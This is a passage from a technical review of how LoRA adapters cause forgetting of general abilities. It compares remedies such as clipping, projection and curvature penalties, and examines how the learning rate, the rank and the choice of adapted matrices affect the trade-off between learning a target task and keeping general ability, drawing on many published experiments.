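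A small reduction in strength can help a lot if the adapter is far too strong. When Xie and Alanwar varied the strength of a rank-256 maths adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 15,562 at four times the normal strength, 13.7 at twice, 7.2 at normal strength and 6.3 at half. Most of the improvement came from lowering strengths that no developer would use, and halving the normal strength lowered perplexity by only 0.9.

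Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this remedy in *MemSFT*, on a model that had lost more of its general ability. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-14B with a single pass over 500,000 biology examples, mostly about DNA, RNA and protein sequences. The model's biology score rose from 6.6 to 32.1, but its average on five general benchmarks fell from 83.2 to 73.6, and its score for following instructions fell from 85.7 to 44.0. Intermediate values of λ gave a reasonable compromise between biology and general performance, but none came close to the researchers' own method, which scored 42.9 on biology and 83.6 on the general benchmarks. However, that method adds a second model of 8 billion weights, which makes it much larger and slower than a rank-8 adapter.

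### Spectral clipping

Developers can also limit the adapter's strength during training. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, write the update as ΔW = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds r trainable strengths. They keep each strength s within limits:

s ← min(max(s, 0), σ̄)

The upper limit σ̄ is a quantile of the singular values of W₀, so it adapts to each matrix. A second rule penalises non-orthogonality among the columns of U and among those of V. Without it, several permitted components could align and act as a single very strong component.

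The method needs no general data. It requires one decomposition of each base matrix, r extra parameters per matrix and slightly more computation during training. In the table, the RoBERTa rows give accuracy at predicting words in book text, and the Llama row gives perplexity on web text.

| Model and target task | General measure: base | Plain LoRA | Clipped | Target score: plain LoRA | Clipped |
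|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, paraphrases | 61.6 | 3.8 | 32.0 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 61.6 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, common sense | 7.6 (lower is better) | 15.3 | 10.7 | 77.6 | 81.0 |

Clipping roughly halved the damage and also improved target scores, but the upper limit may not account for all of the improvement. Wi and Park also tested a version with the same U, Σ and V and the same orthogonality constraint, but no upper limit. On the sentiment task, this version kept 49.7% accuracy on book text, only 1.6 points less than the clipped version. On paraphrases it kept 17.6%, so the limit made a real difference there.

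Their theoretical argument is weaker. They derive a lower bound on forgetting that grows with the singular values of the update, but it multiplies the update's size by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. This eigenvalue is zero whenever some small change to the weights has no effect on the output, as when one matrix in a transformer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to compensate. The bound is then zero too, so it doesn't imply any forgetting, however large the update is.

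### Projecting the update away from general inputs

Shrinking and clipping act on the strength of an update. Projection changes which inputs it responds to. Let the columns of K be unit vectors, at right angles to each other, that cover the directions general inputs use. The developer replaces A with

A′ = A(I − KKᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of each row of A that lies along the protected directions. For any input k within them, A′k = 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

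In the earlier two-dimensional example, A was (1, 1) and B was (1, 0). Protecting the input (0, 1) means subtracting (0, 1) from A, which leaves (1, 0). The table shows how much the adapter adds to the first entry of the output.

| Adapter | Original target (1, 0) | Protected (0, 1) | Unprotected (1, −1) | Overlapping target (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, A = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shrunk by half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
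| Projected, A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the original target, projection removes the side effect without weakening the intended effect, whereas shrinking halves both. If the target input is (1, 1) instead, it overlaps the protected input, and projection halves the adapter's effect on it. A developer who applies the projection throughout training can restore the full effect, because training can double A to (2, 0). This works only if part of the target input lies outside the protected directions.

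In the example, the original adapter did not affect (1, −1), but the projected one does. Protecting one general input can therefore make the adapter affect another, so the protected sample needs to cover the abilities that matter.

In practice, developers run general text through the base model, record the inputs to each layer and find the directions in which those inputs are largest. Inputs from varied text tend to spread at least slightly over most dimensions, so developers have to choose a cutoff for which directions to protect. Protecting more directions leaves less room for learning the target task.

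Researchers have built several variants:

- AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, projects the weight change itself so that it has no effect on a chosen set of inputs.
- LoRA-Null, from *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025), uses general samples to start the adapter in directions those samples don't use. Training can move it out of them again, because each gradient step shifts the rows of A towards or away from the training inputs. Freezing A would prevent this.
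- MiLoRA needs no general data. It starts the adapter from the weakest components of W₀, on the assumption that these matter least. *OPLoRA* (2025) points out that this does not explicitly address forgetting.

Protection for individual layers can also weaken during training. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the projection holds for fixed inputs to a layer, but further training changes those inputs. With a cutoff, the protection is only approximate, so small errors in early layers alter what later layers receive. If every layer protected a sampled text exactly, each would pass the same vectors to the next as before, and nothing would drift.

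Projection also shows that the number of intruders is at best a rough guide to the damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues identified intruders by their output direction u, but a component changes the layer's output only for inputs that overlap its input direction v. A strong intruder whose v is at right angles to all general inputs would leave the layer's output on those inputs unchanged. In the example, the harmful and harmless adapters have the same output direction, so u alone cannot distinguish them.

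### Penalising changes to sensitive weights

LaLoRA, from Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, doesn't forbid any direction. It makes some changes more expensive than others:

1. Attach an untrained adapter and run a few batches of general data through the model.
2. For each adapter weight, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer, square it, and add up the squares over the batches. The total, Fᵢ, estimates the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss on general data would rise if weight i moved.
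3. Train on the target task, minimising the target loss plus (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ is the weight's current value, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the target loss is (θ − 1)². With the penalty added, the total loss is lowest at θ = 2/(2 + cF). The weight moves to 1 if F is zero, to 0.5 if cF is 2, and to 0.1 if cF is 18.

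In this simple version, the penalty applies only to B. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, and B starts at zero, so at the starting point F is zero for every entry of A.

Sliwa and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on the school maths problems of GSM8K. They measured general ability as average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. Each result is an average over three random seeds. The uniform penalty in the table is LaLoRA with every Fᵢ set to 1, so it needs no general data. MIGU, another published method, updates only the weights linked to large outputs.

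| Method | General accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour the target | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Uniform penalty, set to favour retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Uniform penalty, set to favour the target | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| MIGU, set to favour retention | 63.8% | 25.3% |
| MiLoRA | 62.3% | 24.2% |

LaLoRA kept 4.0 points more general accuracy than plain LoRA and lost 0.8 points on the target, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The curvature information helped when the penalty was strong, because a uniform penalty then retained slightly more general accuracy but lost 6.4 points on the target. When both methods were set to favour the target, they performed almost identically, so the gain there came from keeping the adapter weights near their starting values, regardless of which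 weights were restricted.

The method needs little data, since one batch from each of three datasets was enough. However, those batches came from the same three benchmarks used to measure forgetting. To partly address this, the researchers also computed the curvature from a single benchmark, and using either WinoGrande or ARC alone reduced forgetting on all three. But all three are multiple-choice tests of similar skills, so this is not evidence that the penalty would protect very different abilities, such as writing in Thai or refusing harmful requests.

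### How far linear models can predict forgetting

LaLoRA estimates sensitivity once, before training starts. That is reliable only if the model still responds in much the same way after the adapter has grown. The simplest version of this assumption is a first-order model, which treats the effect of a weight change as proportional to its size:

change in output ≈ gradient × change in weights

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using plain gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps. For each fact they wanted to protect, they tracked the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero.

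The first-order model was very accurate for small changes, with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 between predicted and actual changes in the margins at a learning rate of 0.002. But five predictions of forgetting that the researchers had registered in advance all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the predictions. With the Adam optimiser, whose variants are the usual choice for training adapters, the response also stopped being proportional after about ten steps.

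Such a prediction was far off for the Llama adapter in the strength test. Perplexity rose by 0.9 between half and normal strength. A straight line through those two points predicts a perplexity of 12.6 at four times the normal strength, but the measured value was 15,562. *The impact of LoRA on Oversmoothing* finds similar behaviour in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where forgetting begins once the update exceeds a certain size or the network exceeds a certain depth.

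Su and Zhang did get useful guarantees from a more cautious approach. They estimated how much each fact's sensitivity changed during a trial run, and made a prediction only if this change was smaller than the fact's margin of safety. Their bound on the probability of forgetting held in all 112 test conditions, and no certified fact was lost in 34,256 checks. But the method could certify only 24% of the eligible facts. The measurements also took about as much compute as 38 training runs of 40 steps, so it would often be simpler to train the adapter and test it.

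### Comparison with a lower learning rate

All these methods add work to ordinary training, and most also make the update smaller, which a developer could do by lowering the learning rate. Xie and Alanwar compared a lower learning rate with their own method, which caps α separately for each matrix so that the adapter should finish training at 70% of the intruder threshold. Their method needs one decomposition per matrix and a constant from an earlier training run.

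They tested it on Mistral 7B, the model with the most intruders, using rank-256 adapters and 1,000 training steps on maths problems. The base model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The capped row gives a range of accuracies because they tried more than one version.

| Training | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, learning rate 0.0002 | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
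| Capped α, learning rate 0.0002 | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| Plain LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The cap removed 62% of the rise in perplexity, but halving the learning rate removed 76% and did at least as well on both tests. The accuracy differences between the last two rows are small enough to be noise, and each result comes from a single training run. Reducing α by the same amount in every matrix also worked about as well as setting a separate cap for each. This makes sense for Mistral, where nearly every matrix was above its threshold, but it means the detailed theory added little to the advice to train more gently.

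This result makes the gains from clipping and LaLoRA harder to interpret. The main comparisons in Wi and Park and in Sliwa and colleagues give one plain LoRA result for each task, and a lower learning rate might have closed part of the gap between plain LoRA and the newer methods. Developers should therefore try a lower rate first, and a more elaborate method only if forgetting is still too high. A lower rate won't always help, though. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the same recipe had raised perplexity by only 0.35, halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 0.14 but left accuracy on both tests essentially unchanged.

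## Learning rate, rank and other training settings

In Mistral 7B, halving the learning rate reduced forgetting more than a purpose-built cap on the adapter's strength did. The learning rate is one of several settings developers choose before training that affect how strong the update becomes or how much of the model it reaches. The evidence is clearest for the learning rate. It conflicts for rank, partly because changing the rank often also changes the strength of the update.

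### What each setting does

Developers usually train adapters with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers rescale the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. After N steps, each weight has moved by at most about ηN, and most have moved less because some steps cancel out.

| Setting | Effect of raising it while the others stay the same |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Larger steps |
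| Passes through the data | More steps |
| Batch size (examples per step) | Fewer steps per pass, with less random variation in each |
| Scaling factor | A stronger update from the same A and B |
| Rank | More directions for the update, but a smaller scaling factor if α is fixed |
| Number of adapted matrices | Changes in more parts of the model |

The learning rate and the scaling factor do similar jobs. Suppose that after some number of steps B has moved from zero to ηb, and A has moved from its starting value A₀ to A₀ + ηa. The update is then

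ΔW = (α/r)(ηbA₀ + η²ba)

Halving α halves the whole update. Halving η halves the first term and quarters the second, so it weakens a long training run more than a short one. (This treats a and b as fixed, which is only roughly true.)

Rank affects the scaling factor too. If α stays at 16, the factor α/r is 2 at rank 8 and 0.0625 at rank 256. Some developers keep the factor at 2 by setting α to twice the rank. Kalajdzievski divides by √r instead of r, because he found the standard factor shrinks too fast and slows learning at high ranks. With his rule, going from rank 8 to rank 256 divides the factor by 5.7 instead of 32. Two studies that both use rank 256 may therefore have very different scaling factors.

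### Similar gains, very different losses

The most detailed study of learning rates and forgetting is by Joshi and colleagues, who trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and not an adapter. They used three target tasks:

- Science: 2,674 multiple-choice chemistry questions.
- ToolUse: 4,046 examples of choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs.
- Bar exam: 1,501 legal questions with explanations.

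Their main test suite for general ability covers nine categories: code, instruction following, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, maths, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. The main experiments used two passes through the data.

Two of the ToolUse runs show how much the settings matter. Their general average covers six tests and excludes maths and the two safety categories. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

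| Model | ToolUse | General average | Instruction following | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 71.76 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 71.57 |
| Learning rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 70.48 |

A developer who looked only at ToolUse would choose the higher learning rate. The lower rate improved the ToolUse score by 1.03 points less, which is one question on the 97-question test, but preserved 9.27 more points of general ability.

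Sometimes the run with the lower learning rate did better on both the target task and the general average. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128 raised its MMLU score by 9.3 points but lowered its general average by 33.0. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, its MMLU score rose by 12.1 points and its general average by 0.6.

The total distance the weights could move doesn't explain these differences. In the ToolUse pair, the gentler run took about 506 steps and the harsher one about 126, so the limits on movement (ηN) were similar, at 0.0051 and 0.0063. In the Llama pair, the harsher run had the lower limit because it took an eighth as many steps at five times the rate. Joshi and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved during training, using several measures, and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot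 catastrophically and runs that didn't. The training loss didn't indicate the forgetting either.

The size of individual steps seems to matter more. This may be because a few large steps early on damage general abilities, and training on the target task alone doesn't push the model to recover them. In one run, severe forgetting did begin early, so the researchers doubt that fewer passes would prevent it. A third pass at a low learning rate slightly improved performance on Science with little change in retention, but it didn't match the best results from higher rates. At low learning rates, the model usually learned the target task at least as well with small batches as with large ones, without forgetting more.

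At the highest learning rate tested, 0.0001, average scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests where the model had to write its answer, and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

### Two rules for choosing settings

Joshi and colleagues propose two ways to take retention into account. Let G be the gain on the target task and R the change in average general ability, usually negative. The first rule is to choose the settings that give the largest value of

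U = G + R

The second is to decide on an acceptable loss, ε, and choose the settings with

the largest G for which −R ≤ ε

The table compares these rules with choosing by gain alone, for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column uses an acceptable loss of 2 points.

| Target task | Largest U: gain | Largest U: loss | Largest gain: gain | Largest gain: loss | Gain with loss limited to 2 |
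|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 | 34.6 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 |

On Science, gaining the last 2.2 points lowered general ability by 7.1 points. On the bar exam, no tested setting gave a large gain with a small loss of general ability, and limiting that loss to 2 points removed more than two thirds of the gain. Tuning the learning rate carefully greatly reduces forgetting on some tasks, but it doesn't let a model learn every task without losing much general ability.

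The first rule gives a point on the target task the same weight as a point on the average of nine categories, so a large gain can justify serious damage. For the bar exam, the model it selected had fallen from 73.3 to 50.4 on instruction following and from 72.3 to 52.9 on maths. The second rule is better for a developer who cares about those abilities, preferably with a separate limit for each.

Two shortcuts reduce the work of choosing settings. The researchers found that using only three tests (MMLU, maths and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choices as using all nine categories. They also suggest starting with the smallest batch size and doing a binary search over learning rates, moving lower whenever the loss exceeds 2 points. This search took 4 training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for Science and ToolUse, but its settings for the bar exam were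 2.7 points worse on U than the best ones.

### Small learning rates when training adapters

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while giving comparable results on the target task. Their main experiments trained all the weights. They also compared several remedies, including LoRA, averaging the base and trained models, penalising large weights, and their own method, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. None of these completely removed the trade-off between general ability and performance on the target task, but their own method gave the best balance. They recommend trying a small learning rate first and adding their method if the model still loses too much general ability.

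Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on adapters in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*. They trained rank-1 adapters for GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million weights, on about 200,000 tokens of medical abstracts. The first two results in the table are changes in perplexity, so a negative number is an improvement. The last is a change in accuracy on easy science questions.

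| Learning rate | Medical text (target) | Wikipedia text | ARC-Easy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 0.0003 | −3.2% | +0.1% | −0.1 |
| 0.001 | −7.4% | +1.1% | −1.2 |
| 0.01 | −7.7% | +10.4% | −4.7 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 barely improved the target result but made the damage to the model's performance on Wikipedia text nine times larger. Below 0.001, lower rates reduced both forgetting and learning. Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in full fine-tuning, but training all the weights caused severe forgetting even at 0.0001, while a rate of 0.0003 was almost harmless for this adapter.

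### Comparing LoRA variants fairly

Researchers have published many variants of LoRA and claimed better results than the original. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) looked at 64 of these papers and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then compared nine LoRA variants with plain LoRA on four models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The target tasks were maths, common sense, code and instruction following. After tuning, the methods' peak accuracies were within 1 to 2% of each other. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on maths at rank 128, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 percentage points apart. An earlier paper had credited one of the variants, PiSSA, with an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K.

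The methods did need different learning rates. PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest components of the base matrix, worked best at about a tenth of plain LoRA's rate. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss's curvature, which they measured to be sharper at PiSSA's starting point than at plain LoRA's. A more sharply curved loss needs smaller steps. For example, if the loss is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature and x is a weight's distance from its best value, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the best value in one step, while a rate of 0.3 doubles the distance with every step.

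A paper that compares two methods at one learning rate may only show which method that rate suits. Claims about forgetting, such as those for clipping and LaLoRA, have the same problem. Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy on the target task, so their results don't rule out that some variants may forget less when properly tuned. To test this, researchers would need to try several learning rates for each method and compare forgetting at equal gains on the target task.

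### A scaling factor that was too high

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) describes an adapter that made a speech recognition model invent text during silence. Akeret trained adapters for Whisper large-v3, which has 1.55 billion weights, to turn Swiss German speech into Standard German text. The first seven runs used a scaling factor of 2, following the common advice to set α to twice the rank. Accuracy typically improved for about one pass through the data, and then the model began repeating itself and making up phrases.

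Whisper has a special output that means "no speech". On silent recordings, the base model gave this output a probability of over 90%, but the model with the adapter gave it 8.8%. The training data partly explain this drop, because they gave the adapter hardly any examples of silence to learn from. The median training clip began with only 0.04 seconds of silence, compared with an average of 1.92 seconds in the test clips. Shortening the silence at the start of each test clip to 0.3 seconds removed the invented text in seven of eight cases.

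In the eighth run, Akeret cut the scaling factor to 0.2, and the invented text and repetition disappeared. The word error rate was 26.3%, down from 27.5% for an earlier adapter on the same full test. Akeret concludes that the high scaling factor was the root cause.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling factor, however, because Akeret also reduced the rank from 200 to 160, raised the batch size from 32 to 256, increased weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), softened the training targets and began hiding parts of the audio. The larger batch alone means an eighth as many steps per pass through the data. The lower scaling factor is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would take a run that changed nothing else. Results from a language model lend some support, since four of the five best adapters that Ashkboos and colleagues found for financial news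 had a scaling factor of a quarter.

### Kalajdzievski's law

In 2024 Kalajdzievski proposed a formula for how forgetting grows during LoRA training. He trained adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 2 7B chat, using either instructions (OpenOrca) or news articles. The ranks ranged from 8 to 256, and each run lasted 260 steps with a batch size of 32. He measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy against the base model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

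Forgetting rose steadily as the loss on the target data fell:

forgetting = s − c × target loss

The fitted straight lines had s = 2.05 and c = 1.73 for OpenOrca, and s = 3.13 and c = 1.06 for news. A fall of 0.1 in target loss therefore went with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news. The lines accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on news.

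He also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of steps, N:

forgetting = S − C[(a/P)^p + (b/N)^q]^ρ

The other letters are constants. As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards a ceiling, S. For OpenOrca, p was 0.035, q was 0.147 and ρ was 7.7. With unlimited steps, the gap between forgetting and the ceiling would be proportional to P^−0.27, so raising the rank from 8 to 256 would shrink the gap by about 60%. The effect over 260 steps was smaller because the number of steps also limited forgetting.

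Changing the learning rate can give a better trade-off between learning the target task and forgetting. Kalajdzievski concluded that developers can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer parameters, because any setting that reaches a given target loss causes the same amount of forgetting. But he varied only the rank and the number of steps, and his law didn't hold when other researchers varied the learning rate. The GPT-2 adapters trained at 0.001 and 0.01 were almost equally good on medical text, yet one damaged performance on Wikipedia text nine times as much as the other.

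### Conflicting results on rank

A higher rank lets the adapter use more directions, so it could do more damage. But an adapter with a lower rank has to learn the same task with fewer directions, which makes each of them stronger. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that when they merged adapters into RoBERTa one after another, its performance on earlier tasks fell fastest at the lowest ranks. Other experiments have found more forgetting at high ranks, or that rank has hardly any effect.

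Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of settings in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*. They trained adapters on code for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, applying them to the attention matrices of a model with 1.58 billion weights. The scores are the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly in code and in English literature.

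| Rank | Code (target) | English |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.0% | 48.8% |
| 16 | 76.2% | 48.6% |
| 32 | 76.5% | 47.0% |
| 64 | 76.3% | 48.3% |
| 128 | 76.3% | 47.8% |
| 256 | 76.1% | 46.6% |
| 512 | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| 1,024 | 76.0% | 43.9% |
| 2,048 | 66.6% | 32.3% |

Scores show no clear trend up to rank 128, and the dip at rank 32 suggests that differences of a point or so are noise. From rank 256 upwards, English scores fall steadily and code scores don't improve. Both collapse at rank 2,048, which suggests that training had become unstable. All runs used the same learning rate, so a lower one might have prevented some of the damage at high ranks.

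Yao and colleagues found that changing the rank had almost no effect on perplexity at low ranks. They trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in turn, then measured perplexity on the first seven, relative to the base model. With adapters on only one matrix in each attention layer, perplexity rose by 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. The order of the texts mattered more than the rank. In another rank-1 experiment, with the first two kinds of text swapped, perplexity rose by 17.9%.

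By contrast, Narula, Sharma and colleagues report in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning* that rank is the dominant factor in forgetting. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions and tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They propose that when the ratio of the rank to a dimension d is below about 1, the model forgets all subjects alike, and that when the ratio is higher, forgetting depends on how close a subject is to the training material. Their test for an effect of rank gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁵, but this doesn't show that the effect is large, or that it would remain if adapters of different ranks had equally strong updates. The proposal is based on 11 experiments with one model and one target task, and four of the five planned validation checks are still to be done.

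The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| Study | Training | Measure of general ability | Effect of a higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalajdzievski | One pass over news or instructions | Agreement with the base model on Wikipedia text | Gradually more forgetting |
| Schafhalter and colleagues | 50,000 steps on code | Next-token accuracy in English | Little effect up to 128, then more forgetting |
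| Yao and colleagues | Eight kinds of text in turn | Perplexity on the first seven | Little effect from 1 to 16 with one adapted matrix per layer |
| Narula and colleagues | Medical exam questions | Accuracy on 57 academic subjects | Strong effect |

Another reason for weak effects at low ranks is that adapters often don't use all their available directions. Researchers measure how many they use with the effective rank. They divide each singular value of the update by the sum of all the singular values to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then compute exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the sum and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

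*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that an adapter's effective rank tends to be far below its chosen rank, and that the adapter uses a smaller share of the chosen rank as that rank increases. In the experiments of *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the effective rank of the gradients stayed close to 1, and ranks from 1 to 32 produced nearly the same forgetting when the tasks used sufficiently different directions. On real benchmarks, forgetting varied more, by 10 to 19% between ranks.

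*Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training* (2024) measured how much the adapter changes a layer's output by the ratio ‖ΔWx‖/‖x‖ for an input x. Lowering the rank from 32 to 16 or 8 made the update smaller overall but didn't reduce this ratio. A smaller, lower-rank update can therefore interfere just as much if it still acts on the directions in which the inputs lie.

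These results suggest that rank has little effect on forgetting within the usual range of about 8 to 128, unless changing it also changes the strength of the update. Very high ranks are riskier, at least when the learning rate stays the same. A developer can choose the smallest rank at which the adapter learns the target task well, but should tune the learning rate before relying on a lower rank to reduce forgetting.

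### Which matrices to adapt

Each layer of a transformer has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. An adapter can modify any of these matrices. Yao and colleagues compared adapters on the attention output matrix alone with adapters on all four attention matrices, and reported the change in perplexity for each.

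| Adapted matrices | Rank | Learning rate | Text just trained on | Seven earlier kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 8 | 0.001 | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| Output only | 16 | 0.001 | −24.5% | +13.3% |
| Output only | 8 | 0.0003 | −21.5% | +14.0% |
| All four | 8 | 0.001 | −23.8% | +21.6% |
| All four | 16 | 0.001 | −21.4% | +27.4% |
| All four | 8 | 0.0003 | −24.0% | +15.8% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, adapting all four matrices roughly doubled the forgetting, probably in part because the total update was larger. At 0.0003, it added less than 2 points. The best comparison is between runs that learned about equally well. The rank-8 adapters on one matrix at 0.001 and on four matrices at 0.0003 improved performance on the target text by almost the same amount, but the one-matrix adapter caused about 4 points less forgetting. This difference is well above the variation between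 random seeds, which was about half a point in a similar experiment.

When only the output matrix had an adapter, forgetting was slightly higher and the target result was worse at the lower learning rate, so lowering the rate doesn't always help when a model learns several tasks in turn.

Schafhalter and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Adding the feed-forward matrices to a rank-16 adapter raised accuracy on code by 0.27 points and lowered it on English by 0.86 points, though both changes are within the noise in their rank results. *Take Only What You Need* (2024), which studied models that process images, found that adapting only the attention matrices reduced forgetting but limited what the model could learn. Adapting only the part that processes images caused more forgetting. The best choice depends on the target task, and a developer who starts with the attention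 matrices alone can add others if the adapter doesn't learn enough.

Yao and colleagues argue that the problem is adding an update to the weights at all. Their method, GAIN, instead multiplies existing weights by trained factors. A version that covers attention and feed-forward matrices improved the model's performance by 17.9% on the text it was training on and by 12.9% on the earlier kinds of text. A rank-1 LoRA adapter improved performance on the training text by a similar 17.6% but worsened it by 7.2% on the earlier text.

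This is good evidence for the method on GPT-2, but the paper's explanation is doubtful. It is that multiplying keeps a layer's outputs within the space the base matrix can already produce, whereas LoRA can move them outside it. But the attention output matrix is square, and a trained square matrix can almost always produce every possible output vector, so LoRA's outputs would almost always stay within that space too. A simpler explanation is that GAIN makes small changes. When GAIN was applied only to the attention output and trained at a learning rate of 0.001, every factor stayed between 0.94 and 1.06.

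## Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

Many developers expect a LoRA adapter to preserve general abilities better than full fine-tuning, because it can change the model in fewer ways. This belief comes mainly from a 2024 comparison of the two methods on code and maths. Later studies disagree about whether LoRA forgets less, largely because they chose learning rates differently.

### The original comparison

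In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and maths, using two methods for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about maths. Instruction training used prompts with answers, totalling 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths, with between 1 and 16 passes through the data.

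The adapters covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices, at ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and a constant scaling factor of 2. The researchers searched for a good learning rate for each method. For maths instructions, they chose 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00005 to 0.0001 for LoRA. They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for maths, and general ability by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

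After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter scored 61.7% on the general tests, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5%. The adapter had also learned less about coding, scoring 22.4% on HumanEval against 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Lower-rank adapters forgot even less, but they also learned less. At rank 16, the general score was 63.5% and the HumanEval score was 16.2%.

In maths, LoRA's advantage in retention almost disappeared. After 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 adapter scored 61.6% on general abilities and the fully fine-tuned model scored 61.8%, although the fully fine-tuned model did far better on GSM8K (29.3% against 20.2%).

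A model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less too, so it's more informative to compare models with similar scores on the target task. Biderman and colleagues made this possible by publishing results for many training lengths. The table pairs rank-256 adapters with fully fine-tuned models that did about equally well on that task, usually after different amounts of training.

| Training data | LoRA: target | LoRA: general | Full: target | Full: general |
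|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 61.7% | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 63.1% | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Maths, raw text | 20.3% | 62.0% | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| Maths, instructions | 60.7% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 59.8% |

LoRA has a large advantage on code instructions. The other differences are at most 2 points, and each result comes from one training run. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for maths, which is a more cautious claim than their paper's title.

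They also used the code instructions to compare LoRA with two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, weight decay and attention dropout (which randomly disables some connections). Neither noticeably reduced forgetting, but the rank-256 adapter learned as much and forgot much less.

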